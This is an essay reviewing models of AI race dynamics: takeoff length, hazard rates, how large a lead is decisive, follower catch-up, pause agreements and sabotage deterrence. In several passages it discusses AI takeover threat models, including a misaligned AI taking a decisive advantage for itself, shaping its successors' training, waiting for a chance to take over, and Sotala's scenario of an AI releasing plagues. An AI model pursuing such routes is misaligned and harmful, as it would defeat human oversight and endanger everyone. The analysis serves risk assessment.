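If the total risk is 75 percent, the cumulative hazard grows by about 0.02 a month for the first 15 months and 0.35 a month for the last three, so 71 percent of races reach month 15 without a catastrophe. If the hazard grew evenly over the 18 months, only 31 percent would.

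An accident is therefore more likely than not to come first only if a decisive strategic advantage requires nearly the whole takeoff, because the chance of having avoided catastrophe stays above one half until about a month before the end. A developer that could dominate the world with an AI halfway up the index would reach that level without a catastrophe 71 percent of the time. If the total risk is 25 percent, the developer is more likely than not to win, whatever point on the index gives it a decisive advantage.

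A rough calculation suggests that the lead might become decisive late in the takeoff. Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind on the same path, the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's four-to-eight-month range for the American lead over China. When the leader is halfway up the index, its AI makes research about twice as fast as the rival's AI does with the same computing power. When the leader reaches the top, its AI makes research about five times as fast. Neither advantage seems large enough to conquer the world, though research speed is a poor measure of military power, and a single breakthrough in weapons could matter more than the average pace.

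The nature of the catastrophe suggests an earlier date. An AI able to take over for itself could presumably do so for a developer it obeyed. As with Bostrom's treacherous turn, the danger of a takeover and the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage would therefore begin at about the same capability, wherever that falls on the index. Few reckless developers would have failed by then, and much of the 75 percent would be the chance that the AI takes the advantage for itself. The two dates need not match exactly, because a misaligned AI could prepare earlier, for example by influencing how its successors are trained.

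Eighteen months may also be the wrong length. Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model with medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. In Gan's model, if a takeoff would last 36 months at the standard pace and the prize is the same, the labs slow down slightly, take 39 months and face a 66 percent chance of catastrophe. If it would last nine months, they race as fast as they can, finish in seven and face a 77 percent chance. The total risk changes little because Gan recalibrates the hazard for each length so that a takeoff at the standard pace always carries a 75 percent risk.

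### No survivors to take over

Even when the catastrophe comes first in Gan's model, it gives careful labs no advantage over reckless ones, because one lab's catastrophe ruins all three. If one lab alone adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals ease off a little, from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, just over a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. If there is no catastrophe, the rivals finish after about 20 months and the careful lab finishes four years later, with about a 1 percent chance of commercial leadership.

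We now assume that each catastrophe removes only the lab responsible. The industry's chance of a catastrophe before month 18 is still 75 percent, but each of the three racing labs contributes a third of the cumulative hazard and so has a 37 percent chance of failing by then. If their accidents are independent, the chance that all three fail is 5 percent. With one careful lab and two reckless ones at the slower pace above, there is about an 11 percent chance that both reckless labs fail and leave the race to the careful one.

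Some losses of control might be limited enough to work this way. The AI Futures Project notes that a takeover is likely to involve many steps, and that it is hard to say when it becomes irreversible. It names an early sign, that a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data center, and a later one, that the government can no longer shut down the leading AI companies. Between the two, the developer might no longer be able to compete, while the government could still shut the system down and a prudent rival could continue. Culling works only if the AI reveals itself in that interval, which could be very short in the last three months of Gan's takeoff.

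### Other estimates of the danger

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are much lower than 75 percent and cover much longer periods. Gan reports that in September 2022 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, gave a 25 percent chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100. He also cites a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2025, with medians of 5 to 10 percent. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12 percent.

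Converting these figures to hazard rates makes them comparable. The conversion assumes that the danger is the same every year, which few of the forecasters would accept. It also assumes that the estimates in the researchers' survey cover 100 years.

| Estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Period | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, full-speed takeoff | 75% | 18 months | 0.92 |
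| Samotsvety | 25% | 2022 to 2100 | 0.0037 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, concerned group | 20% | to 2100 | 0.0029 |
| Grace's survey, medians | 5 to 10% | 100 years | 0.0005 to 0.0011 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptical group | 0.12% | to 2100 | 0.00002 |

The AI Futures Project's rate is about 250 times Samotsvety's, mostly because Samotsvety's is averaged over a much longer period. Samotsvety's 25 percent covers 78 years, and if nearly all the danger falls in one 18-month takeoff during those years, the hazard rate during the takeoff is 52 times the average. The remaining factor of 4.8 is the ratio of the cumulative hazard for a 75 percent chance to that for a 25 percent chance.

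Part of the remaining factor also comes from different conditions. The 75 percent assumes a race at full speed, while the 25 percent covers every way the century might go, including futures with good regulation and futures with no takeoff at all. A rough correction is to weight Lifland's takeover risk under each policy by the midpoint of the odds that *AI 2040* gives that policy, which yields an average risk of about 61 percent. Moving from the race to this mixture of policies accounts for a factor of about 1.5. The last factor of 3.3 comes from disagreement about how dangerous a takeoff would be and from Samotsvety's chance that none happens before 2100.

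The correction for policy could be larger. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives takeover risks ranging from 7 percent under the most cautious plan to 75 percent with almost no dedicated safety effort. The cumulative hazard is 19 times higher in the second case, although the same person made both estimates. If Samotsvety expected fairly careful development, it might not disagree with the AI Futures Project at all. Greenblatt's 75 percent is not independent support for the project's figure, because he later co-authored *AI 2040*.

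The disagreement is easier to see in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, where both groups forecast the same thing over the same period. The concerned group's cumulative hazard is 186 times the sceptical group's. Different conditions cannot directly explain this gap, though the groups may have expected very capable AI to arrive at different times. If all the danger falls within an 18-month takeoff, reckless developers have an 80 percent chance of reaching the end of it under the concerned group's forecast and about a 99.9 percent chance under the sceptical group's.

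## A takeoff lasting years or decades

Slow progress leaves more time for an accident to stop a reckless developer. A lead of a few months also gives less of an advantage, so winning should take longer. If the leader fails, a rival has time to pick up roughly where the leader stopped.

### Could a slow takeoff have no winner?

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth, since national economies have recently doubled about every 30 years and doubling in four takes growth of 19 percent a year. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

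People often cite him for a stronger claim, which Kokotajlo (2019) summarised and then argued against in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. On this view, sudden jumps in technology are rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Trade and theft spread its innovations, and its rivals can form a coalition against it. The future would then look like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with several powers close together in the lead.

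If no developer can ever gain a decisive strategic advantage, even a small constant risk of self-inflicted catastrophe eventually ruins every reckless one. Everyone else would then only need to survive until that happened.

### Thirty years of progress in four months

Kokotajlo accepted the forecast of a faster Industrial Revolution but thought it left at least a 30 percent chance that one project, or one AI, could take over the world. His evidence was how quickly weapons have gone out of date. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A fighter plane could shoot down planes built 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. He also borrowed the Elo rating from chess, in which a 400-point advantage means about a 90 percent chance of winning. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had that advantage over the entire world of 1910.

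Nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, and the leading powers kept each other in check. But if AI makes progress 10 times as fast, 30 years of progress would take 3 years, and at 100 times the speed it would take less than four months. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. The American nuclear monopoly lasted longer, despite Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project.

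Kokotajlo argued that a project could build such a lead without out-innovating the rest of the world. In his model, every project can use all published innovations plus any it has discovered and kept secret. The project with the most secret innovations therefore leads, even if it has made only a small share of all innovations. If innovations also make it easier to find more, its stock of secrets grows faster than anyone else's. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than technological progress, because they would still depend on people.

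Secrecy is expensive, though. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies can go years without a profit, and that DeepMind was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Christiano objected in the comments that a project that sells its technology can reinvest the income and outgrow one that doesn't. This objection gets stronger as the economy speeds up. If competitors' funds double every year and a secretive project's funds stay the same, its relative spending power falls to an eighth in three years. Another commenter suggested selling the use of an AI without revealing how it works.

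Kokotajlo's own example also needs a correction. He imagined a leader whose lead shrinks from a year to six months, and said this would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is like 5 to 50 years, so it meets his 30-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

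Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, writing in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival finds 100 ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If everyone becomes ten times as productive, the rival can find the same 300 ideas in 0.3 years. The speed-up also cuts the lead needed to conquer the world from 30 years to 3, so the leader still has only a tenth of the lead it needs. It would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

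Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Public research is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind supplies 90 percent of the acceleration, the leader's lead in distance grows slightly, while its lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

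The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on how much of the research the leader does itself. Suppose the stock of ideas doubles every year and the follower has only the public ones. A leader that finds 10 percent of its new ideas itself will eventually hold a steady lead of about eight weeks, which is too short even at 100 times the old speed. If it finds 30 percent, the lead settles at about six months, which might be enough at 60 times the old speed. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

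Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive and that such leads were reasonably common. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could take over the government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods.

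Kokotajlo's 30-year standard is also doubtful, because a state's strength depends on the trade and logistics of its time. One commenter argued that the Germany of 1939 would have collapsed if transported to 1910. Its tanks would have won wherever they arrived, but Europe then could not have supplied enough fuel or good enough steel to keep them running. Kokotajlo first answered that Germany could have seized western Europe's industry in time, then conceded that the commenter might be right. An AI company with a 30-year lead would have a similar problem, since it would still depend on chips, electricity and machines from firms without that lead.

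### Winning with one capability

An AI may not need a general lead of 30 years if it is good enough at one kind of attack. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher, has described several ways in which AI could gain power. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, lists three sudden ones:

- Somebody writes an efficient program for general intelligence when powerful computers are already plentiful, so thousands or millions of copies can run at once.
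- AI designs faster hardware, runs on it, and designs the next generation sooner.
- AI goes through an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described.

In his fourth route, companies and governments gradually automate one task after another to save money, until AI systems run large parts of society.

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala argues that a small edge in one crucial field might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage if attack is easier than defence in that field. His example is an AI that is better at biological warfare than people are at defending against it, and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned buildings. The AI would have to be able to rebuild afterwards, because it would destroy itself if it relied on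 human-run power plants. A human developer has much more to lose from a plague, so this route seems better suited to a misaligned AI than to the company that built it.

A slow takeoff could also produce the kind of disaster that culling requires. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defines a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning global damage with ten million or more deaths. With several AI projects under way, an AI might attack before it was strong enough to win, because waiting would give a rival AI time to win first. A failed attack might ruin the AI's developer and spare other developers. But Sotala warns that a disaster of this size could disrupt institutions and make coordination harder, which would make the next loss of control more likely or more damaging.

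A gradual takeover may involve no accident that sets any company back. People may know that handing decisions to AI is risky but keep doing it because it is profitable and much of what they have built depends on it. The companies that hand over control fastest may do best until humans lose control.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A reckless country might also win by growing faster than everyone else. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether this is economically possible, setting aside military intervention.

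At present, a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, because it could spend its output on chips and robots that would produce more output. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any time is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

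If countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks an AI lead might lift the United States above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (Eight times a quarter is more than 100 percent, so he presumably multiplied the ratio of American output to everyone else's.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

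However, no country is self-sufficient. Making chips requires parts and machines from many countries, and Davidson considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would keep its share, and its output would soon recover if it doubled every year or every week. He therefore doubts that dependence on trade defeats the argument.

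Davidson takes imitation more seriously, since followers can copy what the leader had to invent. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make more money by selling their services abroad, and much of the new machinery would be built there. To outgrow the rest of the world, the US government would have to block sales that made the country richer. He thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort. The groups most likely to attempt it are an American-led bloc trying to exclude authoritarian countries and a small group that has seized power in the United States.

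Countries might also hesitate to join a bloc for fear that some of its members would later combine against them. If 51 people out of 100 can combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own economy from splitting.

Even a country with 90 percent of world output might lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology and others caught up. It could make the lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources while it was still far ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the country would keep its advantage even after others had copied its technology.

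Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could do all this. The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would overtake the rest of the world in nine months, perhaps before it lost its monopoly on the best AI. But he estimates that just after AGI, doubling would take about a year, so overtaking the rest of the world would take nine years. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI software first improved rapidly.

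Kokotajlo is more confident. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argued that even a small country could outgrow everyone if it had a lead of years, or possibly months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson agreed that a country could do it if it acquired more than half of the world's useful physical capital within six months, but was unsure whether factories and robots could multiply that quickly. He also thought that firms such as ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, could demand a large share of the profits or work with a rival instead.

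### How long outgrowing the world would take

To go from 25 to 99 percent of world output, a country has to raise the ratio of its output to everyone else's from 1/3 to 99, a factor of 297. The natural logarithm of 297 is 5.7, so the time in years is 5.7 divided by the gap between the country's continuous growth rate and the rest of the world's. The table also shows how long the country takes to reach 50 percent, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe until then at a hazard rate of 5 percent a year.

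| Gap in growth rates | Time to 50% of world output | Chance of getting there | Time to 99% | Chance of getting there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 11 years | 58% | 57 years | 6% |
| 50 points a year | 2.2 years | 90% | 11 years | 57% |
| 100 points a year | 1.1 years | 95% | 6 years | 75% |

With a gap of 10 points, catastrophe would almost certainly stop the country before it had 99 percent. But it has a better-than-even chance of getting more than half, and Davidson argues that the others may then be unable to catch up economically, though they could still go to war.

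Five percent may be too high for a whole country. The Soviet record suggests 2.4 percent a year, which would give a country about a one-in-four chance of lasting the 57 years.

The table assumes a constant gap between growth rates, but in Davidson's equation the gap widens. Suppose a country starts with 60 percent of world output and grows at 10 percent a year, while the rest of the world combined grows at 6.7 percent. If those rates never changed, the country would need 126 years to reach 99 percent and would have a 0.2 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for that long. If growth accelerated as the equation predicts, it would need just under 10 years and would have a 61 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Its output would by then be doubling every 13 days. Davidson finds it plausible that the physical economy could eventually double in weeks.

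### Estimates of how long a takeoff would last

In 2023, when he worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. On the condition that AGI arrived by 2100, he gave these probabilities:

| Length of takeoff | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% |
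| Under 1 year | 25% |
| Under 3 years | 50% |
| Under 10 years | 80% |

If winning took as long as the takeoff, a reckless actor with a hazard rate of 5 percent a year would fail first only about a quarter of the time. This estimate uses a takeoff length near the middle of each range, and 20 years for the longest takeoffs. Davidson warned that his numbers were not robust. They relied on a high estimate of the computing power needed to train AGI. When he assumed a hundred-thousandth of that amount, he put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at 40 percent.

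Davidson now asks instead how long AI will take to go from broadly human-level to superintelligent. In 2023 he had already guessed that this would take less than a year unless people chose to slow down. In the debate with Kokotajlo, he treats this transition as a software explosion, followed by a possibly much longer industrial explosion in which factories and robots multiply. Kokotajlo expects the two explosions to overlap.

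If the software explosion comes first, most of the danger of losing control presumably comes with it, as AI passes human ability, while the economic victory might come years later. A reckless actor that kept control through the first few months would then have most of the step hazard behind it, and the long industrial phase would add mainly state hazard. A catastrophe could still stop the actor at any time in those years, but the annual risk might be much lower.

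### Learning from accidents

A slow takeoff also gives people time to make AI safer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that gradual progress is safer. Christiano expected a slow takeoff to leave some time for researchers to try out safety methods and for governments to respond, but he warned that a few years might not be enough for people who hadn't prepared.

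Reckless developers benefit from this as well. They can copy a careful rival's safety methods, and they can fix the faults behind their own smaller accidents, as the United States did when it stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers around the clock. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 5 percent a year and declines at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. The cumulative hazard then never exceeds 0.5, however long the race lasts. The chance of lasting 57 years is 61 percent, compared with 6 percent if the hazard rate stayed at 5 percent.

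A reckless developer that learns from small accidents is probably better for everyone else than one that destroys itself. But it may still be less careful than its rivals, and learning makes it more likely to win. Its improvement may also be misleading, because fixing the faults that caused those accidents may do nothing about a misaligned AI that is waiting for a chance to take over.

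## When rivals catch up, sabotage or agree to stop

In the takeoffs described so far, how long a reckless leader needs to win has depended mostly on how fast it moves. Its rivals can lengthen that time by copying or stealing its work, attacking its data centers or negotiating a halt. How much this helps depends on how large the lead must be before nobody can reverse it.

### How large a lead is decisive?

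In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had no more troops and tanks than Iraq, but its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a shorter lead could be enough with superintelligence because he expects it to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

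His standard is close to Kokotajlo's 30 years. A six-month lead meets that only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. Aschenbrenner still finds it plausible that "mere months" could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because the leader might have superhuman AI while its rival had only roughly human-level AI. The leader might then shut down its rival's armed forces by hacking, without first building new weapons.

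Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, answer that the lead may have to be much larger. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. Supporters of racing seem to assume that some level gives its holder power over everyone one level below. If progress is more continuous, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15. The paper also cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI is unlikely to quickly bring military dominance. On that view, armies will still need large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast anyone can build them.

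They also doubt that a leader could get so far ahead. Each advance may take more computing power and data than the last, while followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs. Spies can also steal the finished model. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would keep out a determined major power. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues more broadly that AI leads do not last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. But even a small gap could still matter a great deal in a fast takeoff.

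Aschenbrenner agrees about theft. In 2024 he thought Chinese spies could easily infiltrate American labs. He also worried that a less cautious country that stole an automated AI researcher could get through the intelligence explosion sooner than the country it had robbed. Theft would then help the more reckless country. The victim would still be running the same dangerous AI, and the thief would have a copy too.

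Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue, as Katzke and Futerman do, that a lead gained in an intelligence explosion may end in loss of control. They say none of their arguments is conclusive, and the arguments lower the expected benefit of racing only modestly.

### Can AI disarm a nuclear power?

A country that leads in AI would also have to deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that the threat of devastating nuclear retaliation limits what the country can force a rival to do, especially when the rival's territory or the survival of its government is at stake. To remove that limit, the country would have to destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once, cut the links between the rival's leaders and their weapons, or build defences that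 make retaliation hopeless.

Submarines are probably the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are large and noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A single one may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine at the same time. AI could help by combining data from thousands of sensors. It seems better suited to finding missile launchers that travel by road, since satellites already collect more images than human analysts can study. But a defender can hide launchers under netting, build decoys or drive the launchers faster.

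If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, it needs a 99.9 percent chance for each. It also cannot test the attack on the real target, so its leaders would be risking retaliation against their own cities based on an estimate.

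Lalwani and Winter-Levy think a cyberattack on the networks that carry launch orders may be the most plausible route. Delaney's review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the counterargument that governments can cut these networks off from outside ones. An attempt to disable a whole arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

Aschenbrenner is much more optimistic about the attacker's chances. He imagines millions of mouse-sized drones sabotaging missiles behind enemy lines, robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each missile, and weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Winter-Levy also allows for unforeseen inventions. He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives the leader new capabilities faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would notice sensors spreading across the oceans or a huge missile shield, but they might not notice that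 the leader had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collected, and could be vulnerable for a time without knowing it. Even then, armed forces usually take much longer to adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it.

Delaney distinguishes an advantage that makes victory nearly certain from one that also lets the leader win with almost no losses. A country might be sure of winning a war and still expect to lose several cities. Nuclear weapons therefore probably delay when a country would dare to use its lead, perhaps by years. They do less to stop a country's economy from outgrowing the rest of the world's, as in Davidson's scenario, unless its rivals are willing to threaten nuclear war over growth.

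### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends his model of competing AI labs to two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower's rate of progress is

own research + δ × (the leader's capability − the follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader to the follower, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In Gan's main example, δ is 10.6 percent and the follower is six months behind. Diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

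If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, which is twice the lead. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. For a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed a, with an initial gap G, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

Gan inferred the 81 percent by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgments of a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. Nobody has measured it. In the constant-speed version, a four-month lead with the same catch-up time would imply 94 percent, and an eight-month lead would imply 58 percent.

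Computing power strongly affects how fast a follower catches up. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to reach the leader's current position, even without any diffusion, because it has more computing power now than the leader had during those six months. The leader can gain time by keeping its secrets better. In the main example, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months.

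A leader that slows down without stopping has to devote about 0.86 percent of its computing power to capability research to be sure of staying ahead. The 0.06 percent that Gan's common rule sets for a single country's labs would let the follower overtake after about 14 months. Slowing down can also increase the total danger. Under a ceiling on monthly risk, the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 percent, but the chance that either country causes one rises from 80 to 97 percent. The total rises because the leader slows late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up and have very capable AI too.

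These figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes its takeoff safely. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower has finished too, the chance of a catastrophe in a full-speed race is 99 percent. With the leader's share at 75 percent, the follower alone would have roughly a 96 percent chance of causing one. The follower is more dangerous than the leader because it learns about safety only half as fast. So even if the leader caused a catastrophe that spared the follower, the less careful country would then lead the race.

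### How long an agreement can last

The two countries could both pause capability research and continue safety research. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 80 percent to 27 percent, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3 percent, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger.

But each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can move. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years, although neither country has improved its AI. The leader therefore has less and less time to discover a secret project and respond.

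Gan assigns made-up values to the outcomes to see when the agreement would fail. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 in an open race, and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond. If the rival catches the cheating in time, the cheater ends up in the open race. Cheating therefore no longer gives a country an advantage once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

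If inspectors discover a secret project at a rate of m per month, and the rival has w months to respond, the chance of discovering it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32 percent, mw must be at least 0.383. This requires m to be at least 0.032 at the start of the pause, or one discovery every 31 months on average, and at least 0.067 after two years. Inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27 units for every unit of m, and the agreement is worth only 1.5 units more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 0.056. That rate is high enough until month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

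Even while the agreement holds, a country that cheated anyway would escape timely discovery 68 percent of the time.

The 18.9 months also depend on what counts as successful cheating. Gan assumes that the follower succeeds as soon as it passes the paused leader, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. But in his main example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would be passed and still finish the takeoff first, because the follower's own research is so slow.

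Gan also tests the assumption that secret progress becomes decisive once it equals what a full-speed project achieves in the first 12 months of the takeoff. That much progress takes 12 months at the start of the pause, but growing computing power cuts this to 7 months after one year and 3.9 months after two. If this assumption applies to the leader's cheating, or to two countries with equal AI and computing power, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4. The table shows how the result for two equal countries changes with the amount of progress required.

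| Progress needed for a decisive lead, in months of a full-speed takeoff | Time a cheater needs after a 12-month pause | Time a cheater needs after a 24-month pause | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3 months | 1.7 months | never starts |
| 9 | 5.1 months | 2.7 months | month 5.7 |
| 12 | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | month 12.4 |
| 18 | 11.2 months | 6.5 months | month 22.8 |

The size of a decisive lead therefore affects whether an agreement is possible, as well as how soon someone could win. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful because a country could gain so much by breaking out of it. With the values Gan chose, Aschenbrenner is right if six months of progress is decisive. If a country has to complete the whole 18-month takeoff, a treaty could hold for almost two years.

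Neither date is a forecast, and the results change with the assumptions. In the main example, halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to at least month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If a country needs two months to restart its program after discovering a cheat, the agreement lasts until month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, it lasts until month 25.5. The pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years, so it would need better terms than Gan's main example.

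A very dangerous race can also make an agreement harder to enforce. When Gan uses the 80 percent risk from his takeoff model, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Restarting becomes the better choice only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. If the total risk of a full-speed takeoff is 25 percent, the threat is credible from the beginning, but the agreement is worth so little that it lasts only a few days.

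The state that is behind may be the most tempted to cheat on an agreement to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough to pause, both race. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other gambles on overtaking it. If the gamble succeeds, the trailing state wins because the leader paused. If the trailing state loses control of its AI, both states suffer.

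### Slowing down without an agreement

Rivals might also hold back because each fears a disaster that would ruin them both. Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms would do this. In their model, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a lower rate β with its rival's. Safety progresses at speed g, measured as a share of the fastest possible development speed. The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would make racing as profitable as it is under the actual danger, starting from the point where AI is only just safe.

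| Effective hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | They may race or keep pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | They can keep pace with safety, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety, but a firm that slows down alone may just lose its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the rival always races. The leader earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. The firms can therefore end up in a dangerous race even though the leader would earn only 1.5 percent less by slowing down.

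When the firms do pace themselves, a leader waits for its rival to catch up, so neither builds a decisive lead. But profits in this model grow smoothly with capability, and neither firm can eliminate the other. The chance of world domination would presumably act like a higher α, which raises both cutoffs, so the danger would have to be greater before either firm slowed down.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can see each other's AI only when it reaches the public, after a fixed delay L. A firm can race in secret for that long and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. At a low hazard, restraint cannot last, however short the delay. Above the upper cutoff, it can last with any delay, and in between it can last only if the delay is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest delay that allows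 restraint is 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, it is 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will use force to stop a rival that pulls ahead in AI. A state that expects a rival's superintelligence to threaten its survival could launch cyberattacks on the project, or even strike its data centers and power supply. If every state expects this, none has much reason to race ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think this situation will arise by default, and they want governments to make it more stable.

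Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives his own probability for each, with the United States ahead and China behind:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70 percent).
- In that case, China attacks the American projects and delays them by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States then backs down to avoid a world war (60 percent).

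Multiplying these gives about 25 percent.

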